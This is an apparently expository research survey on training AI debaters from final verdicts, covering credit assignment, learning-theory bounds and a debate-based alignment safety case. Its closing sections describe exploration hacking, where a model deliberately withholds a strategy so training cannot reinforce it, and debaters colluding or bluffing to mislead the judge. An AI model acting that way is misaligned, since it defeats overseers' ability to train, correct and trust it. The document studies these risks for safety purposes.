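In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined which decisions improve when training uses only the final result. They put trained and untrained models in the same state and compared 16 possible next actions from each. In FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In a coding task, they counted how many tests each program passed.

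GRPO training made the agent better at recovering from mistakes but did not improve its ordinary moves. The trained model chose better actions than it had before training in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of coding states. After the researchers introduced an error, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%.

Recovery takes time, so the trained model did better than the untrained model with all ten turns available but worse with a quarter of them. With all ten, it solved 59.0% of coding problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3%. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, compared with 34.0%.

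Rewards based on the exact value of each move largely fixed this weakness in FrozenLake, but such values are rarely available in realistic tasks. Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to score each action out of ten, but even this strong model's scores were not consistently good rewards across tasks.

Varying the number of turns allowed during training worked better. The researchers kept the usual rewards but sometimes gave the agent only a tenth of its normal turn limit. With a quarter of the normal limit, agents trained this way had a success rate averaging 7.5 percentage points higher than agents trained the ordinary way, across four tasks and three training methods. Much of the weakness with few turns therefore came from too little practice at finishing quickly, rather than from how training divided the credit.

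### Which findings carry over to debate

#### An opponent that keeps learning

A shop's database doesn't get harder to use as the agent improves, but in a debate the proposer learns to answer the critic's attacks. A value predictor may then keep overrating an old attack until it has been trained on enough new debates. VETTA's gains are therefore less certain in self-play, especially if the trainer relies more on the predictions than on the verdict. *From Reasoning to Agentic* counts only four multi-agent methods among the 56 core ones it reviews, so there is little evidence to settle the question.

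Equal credit needs no predictor, and Liu and colleagues have used it in games against a changing opponent. But Zhou and colleagues stopped their comparison after one update, so it can't show how equal and concentrated credit would compare as both debaters improve.

A version of the recovery finding might hold for debate, where training on the final verdict could make debaters better at answering attacks without improving their opening arguments. Researchers could check this by having trained and untrained debaters continue the same unfinished transcripts. The weak results with few turns are less worrying, because those agents had trained with a higher turn limit, whereas debaters usually train at the length they will use.

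#### A judge that can be wrong

TRACE is the hardest method to transfer to debate because it needs the correct answer during training, which debate is meant to work without. If the trainer replaced the correct answer with the one a debater was defending, the reward would measure how convincing the transcript was, and an unsound argument could receive as much reward as a sound one.

The advantage of a graded final reward should carry over better to debate. Two votes from a judge give three possible scores, and three were enough in the retail experiment. But the retail scores measured real changes in a database, while a split vote may only mean that the judge is inconsistent.

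GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty in scoring actions is also a reason not to ask a debate judge for quality scores, particularly when the judge is weaker than the debaters. This difficulty matters less if the trainer uses the judge's confidence only as a baseline.

#### One refutation that decides the verdict

The retail agent needed a chain of correct actions, but a critic may need only one good turn. In the artificial task, concentrated credit worked better when it could cover every necessary turn. It might therefore work in a debate if the judge recognises a refutation at once, even though the evidence from tool use favours equal credit.

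The possible gain is small in short debates, though. A critic with two turns can misplace credit on at most one of them, so by the earlier estimate of noise, perfect credit would reduce the number of debates needed by roughly half. An easy control would be to swap the credits for the two turns in a random half of the debates. For example, if the judge's scores give the critique +0.5 and the closing statement +0.3, the critique would get +0.3 and the closing statement +0.5. If the critic learns to refute just as quickly with the swaps, the judge's scores have not helped to identify the refutation.

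Some refutations depend on a chain of choices. In a recursive debate, a critic may have to choose the false subclaim at four successive levels before the judge can see the error. Crediting only the last turn would give the critic no reward for the earlier choices that led to it, which is the same problem the retail agent had.

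## What learning theory says about one verdict per debate

An experiment can show that one training method beats another, but a better version of the losing method might reverse the result. Learning theorists instead ask how much data even the best method would need. If having the judge score every turn could reduce that amount by an enormous factor, trainers would have a strong reason to do it.

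Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared two records of the same attempts at a task, one listing the reward for every step and the other only the total. They proved that, under certain conditions, learning from totals may take more attempts, but only by a factor polynomial in the number of steps $H$. For 20 steps, a polynomial factor such as $H^3$ is 8,000, while an exponential factor such as $2^H$ is over a million.

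### Recovering step rewards from totals

Their method turns totals into estimated step rewards:

1. Split the attempts into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals.
3. Use them to fill in the missing rewards in the second half.
4. Run any standard algorithm that learns from recorded step rewards.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a policy $\pi$, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the estimate that the fitted rewards give. With $n$ attempts, the error is at most about

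$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $C$ measures how well the recorded attempts cover what $\pi$ would do. For a fixed error, $n$ grows as $H^3$. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes a single extra factor of $H$ to having only totals. For a four-turn debate, that would mean roughly four times as much data, ignoring constant factors.

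Jia and colleagues show that errors in the fitted reward cannot cancel often if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes. Frequent cancellation would make the second step of the method unreliable, because the reward could be 0.3 too high for one step of an attempt and 0.3 too low for a later one, and the total would still match. But if the errors before the shared situation varied between routes, they could not all cancel the errors after it, and some totals would be wrong.

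### What a rare refutation does to the guarantee

The number $C$ is the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{how often } \pi \text{ reaches a situation and takes an action}}{\text{how often the recorded attempts do}}$$

If the recorded critics name line 7 in 1% of their critiques and a better critic would name it every time, the ratio is 100, and learning requires 100 times as much data as it would with perfect coverage. If no recorded critic ever names line 7, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

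Step scores would not solve this problem, because a judge who scores every turn still cannot score a refutation that nobody wrote. Jia and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, any method needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

$C$ is also larger in debates than in many other tasks. A debate's state includes the whole transcript, so two debates that differ in their first turn never reach the same state again, whereas two routes through a maze can lead to the same square. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for language models, where $C$ compares complete transcripts instead of single actions. If a good critic must make two unusual choices, each of which the recorded critics make one time in ten, the ratio is 100. With four such choices, as in a recursive debate with four levels, it is 10,000.

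The theorem also assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards. The changes in the judge's confidence satisfy this, since they add up to the verdict minus 0.5. But a verdict can depend on a combination of choices that no sum of separate scores captures. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that learning from some outcomes of this kind, including one that requires success at every step, can take exponentially many attempts even when each action is well covered. For example, if 20 steps each have two options and the attempts choose at random, each correct option appears in about half the attempts, but only about one attempt in a million gets all 20 right, and a failed attempt doesn't show which steps were wrong.

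### Scores that are safe to derive from outcomes

Trainers can use replays to turn final results into step scores. Jia and colleagues prove that the best strategy stays the same if the learner's reward for each step is the action's advantage under some fixed policy $\mu$. This is because the advantages along an attempt add up, on average, to how much the learner improves on $\mu$, and the learner cannot change $\mu$'s own performance.

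Rewarding each action with $Q$, the expected final result after that action, can fail. Jia and colleagues constructed a task in which the policy that earns the most $Q$-reward falls at least 1/3 short of the best possible total, on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the earlier objection that adding up the judge's confidence after every turn rewards a debater repeatedly for being ahead. These proofs cover one learner in a fixed environment, so they apply to a debate only while the opponent stays the same.

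### When the learner gathers its own data

The method above learns from a fixed record, but debaters in training keep writing new debates. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to learners that choose what to try. If a limited set of experience can cover everything the learner's policies might do, totals are again almost as good as step rewards, though learning from them takes about $H$ times as many attempts.

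But they also found a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially in $d$ with totals alone, compared with $d^2$ with step rewards. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward. So a single verdict may not be enough even when a debate has only a few turns.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for step feedback, but it is hard to apply to debate because a judge's score for an unfinished debate may be wrong, whereas the step rewards in this task are accurate by definition. Chen and colleagues also show that a learner can get stuck if it first fits a reward model to past totals and then relies on that model to decide what to explore. A trainer who uses a verdict predictor would have a similar reason to keep updating it as the debaters try new arguments.

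### One verdict per debate

Lechner and colleagues study debate as a learning problem. They doubt that even a very capable AI will solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and expect its advantage over people to come mainly from facts it has learned about the world. Earlier theoretical work, such as *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, let the debaters look up which arguments would do well. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters must learn this from the verdicts.

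There are $T$ debates. In each one, the proposer receives a question and gives one of two possible answers, then the two sides exchange arguments and receive a verdict. Nobody tells them the true answer. The model uses four main terms:

- A verifier is a rule that turns a question and a transcript into a verdict. For each question, the proposer can make it accept exactly one answer whatever the critic says, and that answer is true. The debaters know a set of possible verifiers but not which one is judging them.
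- A mistake is a debate in which the proposer gives a false answer, whether or not it wins. The number of mistakes is $M$.
- A debater's loss is the number of debates it loses. The losses of the proposer and critic, $L_{\text{prop}}$ and $L_{\text{crit}}$, add up to $T$.
- The critic's regret is its loss minus $U$, the number of debates that no critic could have won, because the proposer gave the true answer and argued for it conclusively. The proposer's regret equals its loss, since a proposer who knew the verifier could always win.

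### A critic with no reason to refute

In the most useful example, every debate is about the same question, which has two possible answers, 0 and 1. The proposer can use one of two arguments, one conclusive and the other inconclusive. If it uses the conclusive argument, the verifier always rules for the true answer, even if the proposer claimed the false one. If it uses the inconclusive argument, the verifier accepts whichever answer the critic names.

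| Proposer's argument | Verdict if the critic says 0 | Verdict if the critic says 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | The true answer | The true answer |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 1 |

At the start, the debaters know neither the true answer nor which argument is conclusive. The proposer chooses an answer and an argument at random and keeps them as long as it wins. After a loss, it discards that combination and tries another. Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy does better against the worst possible critic.

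Now suppose the critic wants to minimise its worst-case loss. In the worst case, the proposer argues conclusively for the true answer every time, and the critic loses all $T$ debates whatever it says. Every strategy is therefore optimal by this standard, including always agreeing with the proposer.

| Proposer's choice | Against a critic that agrees | Against a critic that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
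| True answer, conclusive argument | Wins | Wins |
| True answer, inconclusive argument | Wins | Loses |
| False answer, conclusive argument | Loses | Loses |
| False answer, inconclusive argument | Wins | Loses |

With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the false answer and the inconclusive argument. Against an agreeing critic, it then keeps winning, never changes its answer and makes $T$ mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least $T/4$. The exact expected number is closer to $T/3$, because three of the four combinations win against this critic and the proposer settles on whichever of them it tries first. The proposer loses only a quarter of a debate on average, so its record looks almost perfect.

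A critic that minimises regret behaves differently, because debates it could not have won no longer count against it. Its best strategy is to disagree every time. The proposer then loses with every combination except the true answer and the conclusive argument. It tries an average of 1.5 losing combinations before finding that one, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many debates follow. The exact expected number is 1, because some losing combinations contain the true answer and so don't count as mistakes.

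The same idea gives a general bound. The proposer makes no mistakes in the $U$ debates that the critic could not have won, so

$$M \le T - U = L_{\text{prop}} + L_{\text{crit}} - U$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two regrets. If both debaters keep their regret low, the proposer must therefore make few mistakes.

The example does not show that training on final verdicts fails. Policy gradient training optimizes for the critic's average result against the proposers it meets, not its worst-case result. If the agreeing critic disagreed even once when the proposer used the inconclusive argument, it would win, and training would make disagreement more likely. The main danger is that the critic never disagrees in those debates, which would leave training with no such win to reinforce.

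### Regret compared with a baseline

Regret resembles a baseline because both subtract something that the critic's reply cannot change. Suppose a critic faces 100 debates, of which 70 are unwinnable, and wins 20 of the other 30. Its loss is 80, and subtracting the 70 unwinnable debates leaves a regret of 10. A critic that always agrees, and so loses every debate, has a loss of 100 and a regret of 30. The difference between the two critics is 20 by either measure. The subtraction matters to Lechner and colleagues because they judge strategies by their worst case, and all critics do equally badly in a run of unwinnable debates.

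A baseline that depends on the proposer's solution also reduces the critic's penalty for losing debates it had almost no chance of winning. If the critic almost never wins against a sound solution, the baseline for that solution is close to zero, and so is the penalty for losing.

The main difference is that regret compares the critic with one that knows the verifier and always gives the best reply, while a baseline compares it with its own average result. If a critic misses the error in line 7 every time, its baseline is low and its advantage is zero on average, but its regret grows with every debate. A trainer can estimate a baseline from past debates, whereas calculating regret requires knowing which debates a perfect critic would have won.

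### Debaters that cooperate

Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which minimising both debaters' worst-case regret does not guarantee few mistakes. One question has an unknown answer, which the verifier announces correctly whatever the debaters say. Every other question has the answer 0, but the proposer must guess which of two arguments is conclusive for each one. If it guesses wrong, the critic can win.

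Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer 0 to the ordinary questions and learn the special answer from the first verdict on it.

When the debaters oppose each other, any proposer facing a series of new ordinary questions loses half its debates on average. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore $T/2$. A proposer that ignores earlier verdicts and guesses at random on the special question never has an expected regret above $T/2$, so it counts as optimal. If every debate is about the special question, this proposer makes $T/2$ mistakes on average.

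This result shows only that the objective allows a proposer to ignore what it has been told, not that opposition prevents learning. A proposer that remembered the first verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and would make at most one mistake. Ordinary training would reward the proposer for using that information.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters may be promising and deserves more study. But their debaters aim to minimise mistakes, and a trainer who does not know the true answers cannot reward them for that. If the trainer instead rewarded both debaters whenever the proposer won, they could earn reward by misleading the judge together. Debate sets the two sides against each other to prevent this.

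### What wrong verdicts cost

Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension $d$ for cooperating debaters, which depends on the set of possible verifiers. It is the smallest limit on the number of mistakes that the debaters can guarantee with a deterministic strategy when every verdict is correct.

In standard online learning, where the learner receives a label after each guess, $k$ wrong labels cause only about $k$ extra mistakes. In debate, $k$ wrong verdicts can cause on the order of $kd$ mistakes.

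The proof uses an example that resembles the search for a rare refutation. The debaters have $4d$ possible arguments about a single question. Either the answer is 0 and every argument leads to the verdict 0, or the answer is 1 and exactly one argument reveals it. The proposer and critic can each test one argument per debate, so they need at most $2d$ debates to test them all. If the proposer alternates between the two answers during the search, it makes $d$ mistakes.

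If the judge may overlook the decisive argument up to $k$ times, the debaters cannot rule out any argument until they have tried it $k+1$ times. With $d = 25$ and $k = 10$, the same search takes up to 550 debates instead of 50, and causes up to 275 mistakes instead of 25. Real judges do overlook decisive arguments. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one judge rejected the true objection about $n=0$.

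Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy whose expected number of mistakes is at most $16kd$. It runs $4k$ copies of the best learner and answers with the majority. In each debate, one randomly chosen copy supplies the arguments and learns from the verdict. At most $k$ copies receive a wrong verdict, so at least three-quarters remain reliable. But even a small share of wrong verdicts can make the guarantee useless. If 5% of verdicts are wrong and $d$ is 20, then $kd$ equals the total number of debates, and the bound is 16 times that.

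Another of their examples shows why the kind of error matters. The true answer is the same for every question, and three of the four possible combinations of arguments lead to the correct verdict. Debaters who choose arguments at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts will make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many debates they have. But if the judge always rules for the false answer in a random third of the debates, the share of correct verdicts falls to

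$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac12$$

The verdicts now contain no information, and the debaters can do no better than guess. Suppose instead that the judge reverses its verdict in a random third of the debates. Some wrong verdicts then become right, and the correct share is

$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac{7}{12}$$

When random errors reverse a minority of verdicts, the majority will still reveal the true answer given enough debates. Errors that always favour the same side can therefore do much more damage than equally frequent random reversals.

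### How far the model applies to training

The model does not divide a debate's credit between turns. In the examples above, each debater makes only one argument, so no debater has several turns to divide credit between. The failures come from the debaters' objectives or from wrong verdicts, and assigning credit more finely would not prevent them.

The learners in this theory also differ greatly from neural networks. They start with a complete list of possible verifiers and can cross off those that contradict a verdict. A language model has no such list and learns by adjusting weights that affect its answers to many questions. These shared weights could make learning much faster, because a critic that learns to spot one kind of algebraic error may recognise it elsewhere. In some of the theoretical examples, knowing the right argument for one question doesn't help with the next. But training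 a network on new debates can make it forget something it had learned, which cannot happen to a learner that keeps every verdict.

Most of these results also describe the worst case. They show that a method can fail under particular conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in debates about mathematics or code.

### What a safety case requires of exploration

A safety case is a developer's set of reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where it is to be used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Part of the argument is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.

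A levelled-off reward curve is not enough to establish this. In the two-answer example, a proposer with a false answer can win every debate against a critic that agrees with it, and training would appear to have finished.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards from strategies they have not tried. Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning it. A critic that lacks the skill to find the error in line 7 would also fail the requirement. Buhl and colleagues suggest that learning theory could help rule out the possibility that training settles on a poor strategy, for these or other reasons.

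One of their ideas for obtaining such evidence is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that reward probably did not depend on the critic's failure to explore. In the two-answer example, this test would expose the false answer as soon as the critic tried disagreeing.

A trainer could also sample many responses from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward further exploration might bring. If one critique in a thousand names line 7, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 3,000 a 95% chance. Other proposals include training a model to predict the benefits of exploration and examining the debaters' weights for signs of missed strategies. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new methods for examining weights in this way, and they call the lack of a robust guarantee a major gap in their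 argument.

The safety case also requires a good judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, as they do in the example of reversed verdicts, but worry about systematic errors, such as those from human biases. They leave open how much systematic error would be acceptable, and warn that exploration does not necessarily help if the reward is bad. A critic that tries more strategies may find the refutation of line 7, but it may also find a bluff that the judge believes.
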